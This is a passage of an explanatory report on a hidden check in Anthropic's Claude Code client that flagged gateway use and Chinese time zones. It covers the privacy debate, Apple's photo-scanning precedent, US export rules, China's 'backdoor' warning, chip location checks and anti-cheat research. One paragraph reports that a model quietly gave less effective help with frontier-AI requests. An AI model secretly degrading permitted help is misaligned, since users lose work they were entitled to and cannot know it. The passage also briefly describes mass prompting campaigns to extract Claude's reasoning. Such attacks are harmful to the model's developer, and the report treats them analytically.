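The effect on ordinary users is partly known. The check sent very little data and was inactive on most machines, but the amount of data is a poor guide to its consequences. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has not said whether the hidden check contributed to such decisions.

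Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers Anthropic described in October wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, and that users can still be charged for legitimate requests that the classifiers block. If that rate applies to individual requests, it allows up to 1,000 mistakes in every million legitimate ones. No comparable figure exists for the hidden check, so it is also an assumption that the check does little harm to legitimate users.

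### Why keep it secret?

The argument for secrecy is that people who know how a company detects them will change what they do. The clearest official version is in the joint advisory, where the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copied material is worth less, which works only if the distillers don't notice.

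There is good evidence that distillers adapt. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different method of making Claude reveal its reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the methods that worked. A check that relies on the client's report is especially vulnerable to this kind of adaptation, because the client runs on a machine the company doesn't control.

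Secrecy also puts legitimate users at a disadvantage, as The Next Web pointed out about the agencies' advice. A customer whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way to know. Nobody has shown that Anthropic used the hidden check to give anyone worse answers. But someone who doesn't know about a check can't explain an unusual gateway or challenge a mistake.

The companies also have to explain why even the existence of a check should be secret. Anthropic openly describes several of its other defences, including its classifiers and identity checks, and evidently expects them to keep working. The hidden check was also hardest to hide from the people it targeted, since a gateway's operator could read the marked requests.

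## The critics' case against hidden monitoring

Critics of the hidden check agree that Anthropic was wrong to conceal it. Some would have accepted the same check if Anthropic had announced it, but others think a company should not enforce its rules on a customer's computer at all.

Thereallo, one of the two people who exposed the check, takes the milder view. Thereallo accepts that companies may enforce their terms and protect their models, and calls the check "not a malicious feature" but a strange choice for a tool that users are asked to trust. Anthropic could have collected the same three bits of information openly by having the client report gateways in a documented telemetry field, publishing the policy, and mentioning the change in the release notes.

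The stricter view comes from an older dispute over Apple's plan to search iPhones for child abuse images. The analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Apple’s Mistake* that people's devices should be their own property, with the privacy that implies, while cloud services belong to the companies that run them. He would have let Apple scan photos on its own servers. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could examine whatever reaches its servers and close accounts over what it finds, but could not have the client search the user's settings for evidence. A documented field would satisfy this objection only if users could turn it off, and resellers would be the first to do so.

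### Boring software and believable promises

Developers can't inspect everything a coding agent does with its access to their machines, so they depend on it to behave as expected, a quality Thereallo calls "boring".

LegitMichel777, who also disclosed the check, was more alarmed. In a Reddit post quoted by The Decoder, LegitMichel777 called it "a fundamental violation of user trust" and warned that a tool with this much access could be used for remote control or data theft. Nobody found Anthropic using the check for either. The warning applies to every coding agent, including those with no hidden code, so it doesn't show that this check was dangerous. But the risk explains why developers care so much whether the company is honest about the client.

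Thereallo also argued that the hidden signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Many of a company's privacy claims are about what happens on its servers, such as how long it keeps customers' code and whether it trains models on that code. Customers can't check these claims, so they have to judge them partly by the company's honesty about things they can check, such as what the client does.

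ZCode's maker, Z.ai, faced the same difficulty in September. It apologised within hours and said that it destroyed uploaded data immediately after use. The Chinese business site Huxiu pointed out in *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026) that outsiders could neither confirm nor refute this. Huxiu also reported that a public changelog entry about "repository snapshot" uploads, dated two days before the discovery, disappeared once the story spread. Z.ai's assurance may be true, but the removal of the entry gives customers a reason to doubt it.

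Anthropic had already apologised for concealment that June. Its Fable model was to give less effective help, without telling the user, with requests aimed at developing frontier AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's admission that it "made the wrong tradeoff" and its promise to make the limits visible. Anthropic had at least disclosed that policy in its system card, the technical document published with a model, whereas it did not disclose the check in Claude Code anywhere.

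Belanger instead contrasted the monitoring with Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude to surveil Americans. That comparison is less damaging, because a company can oppose mass surveillance and still want to know who is reselling its product. The Fable episode is more relevant, since in both cases Anthropic hid from users how it was treating them.

This means users can't assume the client does only what the documentation describes, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic breaks its promises about retention or training.

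### Apple's photo-scanning plan

Apple announced its plan in August 2021. An iPhone would compute a short code, called a hash, from each photo due to be stored in iCloud, Apple's online service, and compare it with the hashes of a set of known child abuse images. Apple would include an image in this set only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Its servers could detect matches only after a phone had produced a threshold number, initially 30, and an Apple employee would then review low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Users could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos.

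That October, fourteen computer scientists and security specialists analysed Apple's plan in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They praised the company for publishing its design but concluded that the design was not secure or trustworthy. They noted that this kind of scanning works against the device's owner, unlike antivirus software, which scans a device to protect its owner.

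The critics' main argument was that Apple's scanner could be put to other uses, since only a policy decision would have limited it to abuse images. A government might be able to find dissidents just by having pictures of protest figures added to the list, and a software update could extend the search from photos to text. Apple had already given in to governments, for example by removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Its rule that two jurisdictions must submit an image would not help if, say, Russia and Belarus submitted the same list.

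China set a precedent with Green Dam, a program it required on all new PCs from 2009. Its promoters advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. At an event held by the digital rights group EFF, Namrata Maheshwari of Access Now warned that governments could use existing laws to demand Apple's technology for other purposes.

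Thompson described the problem as one of capability and policy. When the US government wanted Apple to break into an attacker's iPhone in 2016, Apple could reply that it had no way to do so. Once Apple had built a scanner, it could only reply that its policy was not to use the scanner as the government wanted.

On 3 September 2021, Apple postponed its plan to scan iCloud Photos for known child abuse images after "fierce criticism" from privacy advocates (Gurman, *Apple delays launch of feature that would scan for child abuse images*, 2021). It dropped the plan in December 2022, stating that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data" (MacRumors, *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos*, 2022). By 2023, Apple was making the critics' argument itself. It said the system was "not practically possible" without endangering users' security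 and privacy (Cult of Mac), and asked how users could be sure that a tool for one type of surveillance had not been reconfigured for another (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023).

Giving up the plan had a downside. Facebook, which scanned images on its service, made 20.3 million reports of child abuse material in 2020, while Apple made 265. The campaign group Heat Initiative told Apple its decision was disappointing, according to Newsio's *Apple details reasons to abandon CSAM-scanning tool, more controversy ensues* (2023).

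Apple's plan is a good test of the two objections because Apple did most of what Thereallo wanted from Anthropic. It announced the scanner in advance, documented it, and let users opt out. The critics still rejected the plan, so they must have objected to more than concealment.

Claude Code's check only partly resembles Apple's scanner. Apple would have examined private photos, and its findings could have led to a police report. Claude Code's check read two settings and reported them to Anthropic, whose service the client was built to use. Apple's scanner would also have been a new capability, whereas Claude Code could already read files and update itself, so the check added almost nothing to what Anthropic could do.

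Users of a coding agent have already given it the ability to act on their machine and send the results to a server, so their protection comes mostly from the company's policy. That makes openness about the policy more important, which favours Thereallo's position. The stricter view is harder to apply here because those actions are the program's whole purpose.

The argument that monitoring can be turned to other purposes still applies to Claude Code, though to a lesser extent. Anthropic could have added competitors or critics to the list of gateways in any update, or a government could have asked it to. There is no evidence that either happened.

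Abelson and colleagues recommend designing any scanner with limits on what it can examine, where it can look, and who sets the targets. Their example is speed cameras that detect only speeding vehicles at one location. Anthropic's check was narrow in what it read, but the company alone chose the targets and hid the lists. Apple would have had to keep the images behind its list secret because possessing them is illegal in many countries, but Anthropic had no comparable reason to hide a list of web addresses.

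### When information leaves its setting

A theory of privacy called contextual integrity helps explain why such a small signal caused so much anger. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to share it with a specialist but not with an employer, so passing on the same fact can respect the patient's privacy in one setting and violate it in another.

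*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies five things to describe a flow fully: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it flows. The table applies them to Claude Code when a developer uses a gateway that forwards requests to Anthropic.

| | Sending a file to the model | The hidden check |
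|---|---|---|
| Sender | The client, doing a task for the developer | The client, without the developer's knowledge |
| Recipient | Anthropic, through the gateway | Anthropic, through the gateway |
| About whom | The developer or employer | The developer and whoever runs the gateway |
| Type of information | Code needed for the task | The gateway's category and whether the time zone is in mainland China |
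| Condition | The developer asked for the work | Anthropic wanted to enforce its rules and told nobody |

Documenting the field would have told developers about the flow, but the information and its purpose would have stayed the same. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argues that notice isn't enough, because people can't understand everything relevant to their choice when they accept a company's terms, and clearer policies won't fix this. She also argues for limits on what a company may collect in a given setting, even with notice.

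The theory doesn't rule out client-side monitoring either. When a new practice breaks existing norms, Nissenbaum presumes against it but then weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that doctors will pass on their records may lie or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Developers who distrust a coding agent may similarly give it less access, which makes it less useful. Anthropic, however, has a legitimate interest in stopping fraud. A documented check of the gateway could plausibly pass this test, but concealing the check from the people whose settings it read is much harder to justify.

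This conclusion is tentative, because coding agents are too new to have settled norms. Nissenbaum also acknowledges that existing norms may favour the powerful, and software companies have largely set the norms for telemetry. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of her theory, reports finding no dissenters among the scientists who discuss it.

Nissenbaum's account of inference bears on the complaint that the check used time zones as a substitute for nationality. The retailer Target used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. Shoppers may accept that a shop knows what they bought but object to it working out that they are pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold the records doesn't automatically cover the inference, and that the sensitivity of the inference may justify stricter rules for the records. Similarly, a computer's time zone is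 harmless until a company uses it to guess someone's nationality.

The complaint is only partly fair. Anthropic's regional restriction depends on location and company ownership, not citizenship, and a time zone is reasonable though imperfect evidence of location. The check would not have marked a Chinese citizen in Toronto for the time zone, but it would have marked an American visiting Shanghai who used a gateway. The danger is that people who see the marks treat "clock set to Chinese time" as "Chinese", and then as "suspect", and outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

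### Who bears the risk of one click

Individual developers often install coding agents and accept the terms, but the code usually belongs to an employer and may contain clients' data. Huxiu argues that consent can't solve this problem, because the person who clicks "agree" is not the one who suffers most if the data leaks.

This argument is stronger against ZCode and Grok Build, which uploaded whole projects, than against Claude Code's three bits about a gateway. According to Huxiu, turning off both of the ZCode settings that looked relevant would not have stopped the upload. One controlled only whether Z.ai could train on the data, and the other only whether its servers indexed it. With Claude Code, the risk was that Anthropic might treat an employer's gateway as suspicious without the employer knowing that the client had classified it.

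Huxiu adds that security rules for AI agents mostly address outside attackers and misbehaving models, not the data vendors collect. It also says that individuals, rather than regulators or auditors, uncovered all three cases.

### Replies to the critics

The simplest defence of Anthropic is that three bits are not surveillance in the ordinary sense. The check did not read files or record what people typed, and Anthropic already received far more revealing material through normal use. This is a good response to those who called it spyware, but it doesn't address Thereallo's objection, which was to where the bits were hidden rather than how many there were.

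Another defence is that the check never applied to most users, because they did not use a gateway. Abelson and colleagues' warnings about searching entire populations therefore don't fit this case well. But every copy of the affected versions contained the code, and users could not tell that it was inactive on their machines. The check also applied to people with ordinary reasons for using a gateway, and Thereallo thought that it "mostly punishes" developers who do unusual but legitimate things. "Punishes" is too strong without evidence that Anthropic acted on the marks, though these developers did bear the risk of a mistake.

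Defenders also point out that barred users had no right to the service. Anthropic may refuse to serve someone in Shanghai, and that person can't reasonably complain of being found out. But the check ran before Anthropic knew whether a user was barred, so it also read the settings of people entitled to use Claude Code. And the right to refuse someone service doesn't include a right to inspect their computer in secret. Anthropic could have refused service based on what reached its servers, or announced the check and let people decide whether to install the client.

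## What the United States and China demand

Anthropic defended the hidden check by citing national security and its ban on use in China. Neither amounts to a legal duty. US export law regulates advanced chips in great detail but has mostly not regulated the use of models over the internet, and no published rule required Anthropic to inspect the settings on a user's machine. China's government treated the check as a security threat, much as it had a year earlier with American proposals to put location checks in AI chips.

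### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the export controls that matter most here. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how BIS has interpreted the word "export". Shipping hardware abroad is an export, as is sending software abroad or offering it for download there. But BIS held that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely on a US server, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS also advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules.

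Someone in Shanghai who sends Claude a question fits this description fairly well. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay on the server, and only text comes back. But the text could itself contain controlled technology, such as restricted details of how to make a weapons component, and a company that sent it to the wrong country might have made an export. The user's location would then matter legally, although the first sign of trouble would be in the answer, which the company's own server produces.

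Users do download the client, so a copy installed abroad could count as an export. But it contains no model weights, and export rules restrict ordinary commercial software far less than advanced chips.

The US government came closest to controlling models themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) to any user in any country. Officials would have judged each application by the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted. The aim was for companies to store such weights abroad only under strict security.

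Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, along with the legal category it had created for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Even in force, the rule would have done little about the conduct that worried Anthropic. It would have applied if Anthropic had copied Claude's weights to a data centre in another country, but a distiller needs only the model's answers.

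Sanctions law comes closer to requiring companies to check where users are, because it covers services as well as goods. American companies may not provide most services to people in Iran, Cuba or North Korea. In 2021, the payment company BitPay agreed to pay about $507,000 to settle claims that it had processed payments for people in sanctioned places. BitPay had their network addresses and other location data but hadn't screened that data. The case shows that a company can face legal claims for ignoring location data it already holds, but it doesn't establish a duty to search customers' computers for more. The United States also has no sanctions programme this broad against China, the only country whose time zone the hidden check looked for.

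The government can also act against remote use directly, as it did with the order of 12 June 2026, but that order came too late to explain the hidden check.

### New rules and unfinished bills

Members of Congress from both parties regard remote access as a loophole in export controls. In December 2025, when four senators introduced a bill to close it, Senator Dave McCormick's office said that the 2018 law behind most export controls does not explicitly address remote access. The House passed a version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to *Remote Access Security Act* from The Lobby, which tracks legislation. The Senate referred that version to its Banking Committee, and The Lobby lists Senate passage as pending.

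The U.S. House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreigner's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the department decided that the use might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The sponsors mostly talk about chips, but the text refers to any "item" under the export law, a term that also covers software and technology. A future rule could therefore reach models that run on American servers. The bill doesn't order companies to check anything, so any duty to identify users would have to come from later Commerce regulations.

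Other proposals are milder. On 26 June, four days before the disclosure about Claude Code, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of the two, Josh Gottheimer, said China must not get round export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy" (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, issue guidance on countering distillation. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim have put forward a separate proposal on distillation.

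On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates remote access by controlling chip exports, over which the bureau already had authority. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and the more than 20 other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

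BIS defines "significant" by the total score of the chips in a single data centre, or in several that operate as one. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit is a total score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

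The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. It also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement. Singapore also has a reputation for diversion in the trade in Claude accounts.

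Export law requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the requirement for "robust due diligence", which extends to direct and indirect ownership. This is the nearest thing in current export law to an order to find out who is using American AI technology. An operator would normally get ownership information from contracts, company registers and the customer, and a programmer's time zone would be of little help in establishing it.

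The rule is also aimed at customers who rent hundreds of chips and can train a model on them, whereas a user of Claude Code only gets answers from a model that Anthropic runs. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on hosted software without abandoning it. But the rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a lawyer might argue that this includes a customer making millions of requests a day to someone else's model. If so, the company running the model would have to find out who owned the customer and apply for a licence, and it could do both without any code on the customer's machine.

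| Measure | Status | What a company must find out about users |
|---|---|---|
| BIS opinions on remote use, 2009 and later | Still partly valid, but narrower since November 2026 | Nothing, if users receive no code or controlled technology |
| January 2025 rule on chips and model weights | Never enforced, withdrawn in November 2026 | Who would receive chips or weights sent abroad |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Who owns or controls the large customers of overseas data centres |
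| *Remote Access Security Act* | Passed by the House, pending in the Senate | Nothing until Commerce writes regulations |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Nothing; reporting would be voluntary |
| Bill on guidance against distillation | Made public in October 2026 | Nothing; NIST would develop guidance |

None of these measures calls for checks in the client. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI urge companies to act against distillers, but the advisory isn't binding. Reporting suspicious customers is voluntary under the Cloud Security Act, which suggests that existing law doesn't require it.

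Export law could even discourage a company from investigating its customers. Many of the controls depend on "knowledge", which under the regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. A data centre operator that collected strong evidence of a customer's Chinese ownership couldn't go on serving that customer as if it had none. The regulations also treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as a sign of knowledge. An operator therefore has good reason to ask the normal questions and act on the answers, but not necessarily to invent new ways of finding out more.

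### Anthropic's stricter policy

Anthropic's own rules go well beyond the law. It doesn't offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region, wherever the company operates. Anthropic argued that such companies can be legally forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own AI development, including through distillation.

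Suppose a Chinese parent company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. If the firm's programmers use Claude Code, they break Anthropic's rules, but under the long-standing BIS position, Anthropic doesn't need an export licence to serve them. If the same firm wants to rent 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, the November rule applies, and the data centre needs a licence. The firm can lose its account for breaking Anthropic's rules, while export violations can lead to heavy fines and, if deliberate, prison.

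Anthropic is entitled to choose its customers, and it may have good reasons to be stricter than the law. Congress may also be moving towards Anthropic's position. But going further than the law requires weakens "national security" as a defence of the hidden check. A bank that checks its customers' identity documents can say that the law requires it to, and the law also limits how it does so. Anthropic was enforcing its own policy by a method it chose itself, and no public body decided what it could collect or heard complaints about mistakes.

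The check also matched the policy imperfectly. A gateway belonging to a Chinese AI company is a reasonable clue to who owns the business behind a request, but a time zone suggests only where the computer is and would not have exposed the programmers in Singapore.

### China's warning

China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), run under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned about Claude Code on 8 July 2026. It said the program contained "security backdoor risks" and posed a severe threat, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). It alleged that Claude Code could send sensitive information to Anthropic's servers without the user's consent, including the user's location and identifiers linked to identity.

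The warning covered the same versions that outside researchers identified. The NVDB advised organisations and users to check their systems at once and uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. It also recommended closer monitoring of network traffic. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the NVDB also recommended tighter control over what programs may connect to.

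This was fairly conventional security advice, and more restrained than the headlines. The NVDB recommended upgrading Claude Code and didn't tell people to stop using it. It thereby accepted that Chinese developers would go on using a product that Anthropic refuses to sell them.

The emphasis on consent has a basis in Chinese law. Since November 2021, China's Personal Information Protection Law has generally required companies to tell people what they collect and why, and has set stricter conditions for sending personal information abroad. The law can apply to foreign companies that serve people in China or analyse their behaviour. The NVDB's warning was not a ruling on whether three bits about a gateway and a time zone count as personal information. That would depend partly on whether Anthropic could link them to an account.

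Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code. This was consistent with its published policy, and it weakens any complaint from a user there who knowingly got round the restriction. But Anthropic's policy doesn't determine what a Chinese regulator may tell people in China about software on their machines, and many of them had Claude Code despite the restriction.

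Some of China's largest companies were among the users. CBS News, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Alibaba told its employees in the week before the regulator's warning that it would ban Claude Code from 10 July because of security concerns. Alibaba may also have had other motives, since Anthropic had accused operators affiliated with it of large-scale distillation less than a month earlier, and it makes a competing coding tool, Qoder. These motives don't make the security concern insincere. An American company in a dispute with Alibaba had hidden code in a program that Alibaba's engineers ran on their work computers, and most security departments would have objected to that.

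Analysts expected the warning to speed up a move to Chinese tools. Chang (2026), in *Beyond Claude Code*, quoted Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, who predicted that more Chinese companies would abandon foreign AI tools, both for security and because of the country's "strategic imperative" to rely on its own technology. That imperative would have favoured Chinese tools even without the hidden check. Stan (2026), in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, described the shift as already under way and listed Qoder, ByteDance's Trae, Tencent's CodeBuddy, and Zhipu's CodeGeeX and ZCode as likely beneficiaries. These forecasts were made within days of the warning and don't show how many developers switched.

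The inclusion of ZCode looks unfortunate in hindsight, because a developer who moved to it in July to avoid Claude Code's three bits could have ended up with a tool that tried to upload entire project histories. The Chinese government's response to ZCode would be a good test of its position. ZCode deserved a stronger warning than Claude Code if the objection is to programs that send data without consent, but it was less of a problem if the objection is mainly to data reaching an American company. It isn't clear whether the NVDB or its ministry took any action over ZCode.

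### Was it a back door?

In computer security, a back door usually means a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. A standard example is a password that a manufacturer secretly builds into a router, which lets anyone who knows it take control of the device.

The check in Claude Code was not a back door in this sense. It gave nobody access to the user's machine, and it could not receive commands, open files or run programs. It only sent information from the client to the server, inside a request the user was sending anyway.

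The NVDB's more specific claims hold up better than its choice of word. The program did report a rough indication of location. The claim about identity is weaker, because Anthropic could have linked the marker to a person only through the account details sent with it. The strongest claim in the warning is that the program sent this information without consent.

People also use "back door" more loosely, for any secret function that serves a product's maker rather than its owner. The check fits that description, but so do functions in a great deal of other software, and the term still suggests an intruder with control of the machine. Antiy's phrase, "backdoor risk", has the same problem.

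Anthropic's ability to update and reconfigure the client remotely comes closer to the strict meaning, but such functions are common in modern programs, and Anthropic documents several of them. The NVDB's complaint, as reported, was about the monitoring mechanism. Upgrading to the next version would not have resolved a complaint about remote control, because Anthropic could also update and reconfigure the newer client remotely.

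### The dispute over location checks in chips

A similar argument over Nvidia's chips had begun a year before. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through companies in other countries. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which originally would have required controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't have. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to keep chips out of countries of concern.

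One such check times a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives five milliseconds after the server sends the message, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not reply to a server in Singapore that quickly, because the cities are over 4,000 kilometres apart. A slow reply proves less, since ordinary network delays could also explain it. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, without revealing its exact address.

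On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip and told it to submit supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market to comply with US limits. The US government had stopped H20 sales in April and said two weeks before the summons that it would allow them again. The regulator cited the American proposals for tracking features. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

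Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected American proposals to build kill switches into chips. He said hackers could exploit them and customers around the world would lose confidence in American technology.

The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a back door in the H20. American politicians were openly asking for location checks but had not yet made them law, so the regulator's concern was plausible as a prediction. The NVDB's complaint about Claude Code was better founded, because Anthropic had admitted that the code existed. Unlike Anthropic's check, the chip proposals were public bills that Nvidia and others could argue against before they took effect.

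An American official sees a chip that reports its location as a way to enforce export law against smugglers, while a Chinese regulator sees a device inside Chinese data centres that reports to a foreign company and perhaps, through it, to a foreign government. Both descriptions can be accurate. Better engineering could make the check more precise or collect less data, but the two sides would still disagree about whose rules should apply to equipment in China. The same disagreement applies to a coding agent that checks whether it is running in a Chinese time zone.

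Commercial interests help explain why the two companies behaved differently. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so a reputation for hidden tracking would have cost it sales. Anthropic had already given up the Chinese market and had no authorised customers there to lose. Its check did more damage to its reputation elsewhere, among developers who were allowed to use the product.

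Nvidia later tried a compromise, confirming in December 2025 that it had developed software that could help data centre operators verify where their chips were. Customers would choose whether to install it, and Nvidia said it planned to publish the source code of the part that ran on their machines. Publishing the code would answer much of the objection to secrecy, but an optional check is of limited use against smugglers, who are unlikely to install it.

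The United States has reacted to Chinese products much as China's internet regulator reacted to the H20. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule banning certain Chinese software and hardware from internet-connected cars, partly because it could collect data about drivers or let someone interfere with the vehicle remotely. BIS acted on what the technology made possible and on the Chinese government's power over its suppliers, and did not need proof that a particular Chinese carmaker had collected such data or interfered with a car.

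## Whether checks on the user's machine catch the right people

A company that flags users of a coding agent is judging individuals, so it can miss someone who is breaking its rules or flag someone who isn't.

Misses are hard to avoid when the check runs in the client, because the person the company is looking for controls the machine. Security researchers call this a man-at-the-end attack. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* contrasts it with an ordinary computer virus, which the computer's owner wants removed. In a man-at-the-end attack, the owner is the attacker and helps the attack succeed. The company's server has only the client's reports about the machine, and the company often has no independent way to confirm them.

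Online game publishers have dealt with this problem the longest. Their experience suggests that checks on the user's machine make evasion harder but don't end it. However, games differ from AI services in ways that affect how much the added difficulty helps.

### How anti-cheat software works

In online shooter games, the most common cheats show the player where opponents are hiding or aim the weapon automatically. Both usually work by reading or altering the game's data in the computer's memory. Anti-cheat software, which players install along with the game, looks for programs that do this.

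Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, surveyed the techniques that anti-cheat software uses. The software checks that the game's files and memory haven't been altered, scrambles the game's code to make it harder to study, and scans the computer's other programs for known cheats and the tools people use to make them. It also identifies players by account, and often by the serial numbers of the computer's parts, so that a banned cheater can't return by opening a new account.

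Early anti-cheat software ran in Windows' user mode, where ordinary programs run in isolation from one another. The cheats ran there too, with much the same powers, and neither side had a lasting advantage. Publishers then moved their software into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect every other program. Windows normally loads code into the kernel only if it carries an approved signature, which publishers can get and cheat sellers generally can't. The publisher's software therefore has more power over the player's computer than the cheat the player bought.

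Riot's Vanguard, which protects the game Valorant, goes further by loading when the computer starts and running whether or not anyone is playing. This caused a dispute when Riot introduced it. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) describes kernel-level software as the most effective kind, but its effectiveness comes from having "rootkit-like privileges". A rootkit is malicious software that hides deep in the operating system.

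### Stronger defences and dearer cheats

Collins and colleagues studied whether all this access achieves anything. In late 2023 they ran 14 tests on each of 11 popular shooter games. Each test imitated one element of a cheat, such as altering a game file, and the researchers recorded whether the anti-cheat software stopped it, banned the account or did nothing. They ranked the games by the results, then collected the prices of cheats for each game from 21 websites. For 37 days they also followed the status pages where nine sellers tell customers whether a cheat is currently working.

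Games with stronger defences tended to have more expensive cheats that worked on fewer days. The strength of a game's defences had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of its cheats and -0.765 with uptime, the share of days on which a cheat was working. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and -1 means that one falls perfectly as the other rises. The table gives six of the 11 games.

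| Game | Where the anti-cheat software runs | Rank for strength | Cheats followed | Average uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from startup | 1 | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 29 | 69.8% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 6 | 10 | 73.8% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 15 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | Joint 9 | 11 | 86.2% |
| Battlefield 1 | User mode, with very few checks | 11 | 3 | 98% |

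Someone who bought a Valorant cheat could expect it to be out of service about half the time. But every game in the study had cheats for sale, and all except Rainbow Six Siege had at least one that stayed in service for the whole 37 days. Outages might make a casual buyer give up, but a persistent one could switch to another cheat.

Updates had a similar effect. After a small update to The Finals, half of the game's cheats that the researchers were tracking went offline within a day. A larger update a few days later took five offline, and all five were back within a week.

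Eleven games is a small sample, and several of them use the same anti-cheat product. Even if the games were independent, a standard 95% interval for the uptime correlation would run from about -0.3 to -0.94, so the true relationship could be fairly weak. The interval for price is much narrower, at about 0.81 to 0.99. Neither correlation proves that strong defences cause high prices. Popularity had almost no correlation with price (-0.101), which is evidence against the alternative explanation that popular games attract both strong defences and high prices.

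The uptime figures also come from the sellers, who have a reason to say their products work. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not buy cheats and try them in live games. They also left out publishers' server-side analysis of players' behaviour, so the study can't show how client-side checks compare with it.

Running in the kernel did not by itself make anti-cheat software effective. Overwatch 2 scored higher than two games with kernel-level software, partly because it banned accounts for lesser offences and required a new phone number for each new account. Warzone's software ran in the kernel but detected none of the tests aimed at the kernel.

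The market was still substantial. Collins and colleagues estimated from the traffic to 80 websites that 30,000 to 174,000 people a month were buying cheats, spending $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. They assumed that visitors bought at the rate usual for online shops. That rate may be too low, because court records showed that one seller sold 5,848 cheats for a single game over 19 months, while their method gave at most 3,699.

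### What game publishers report

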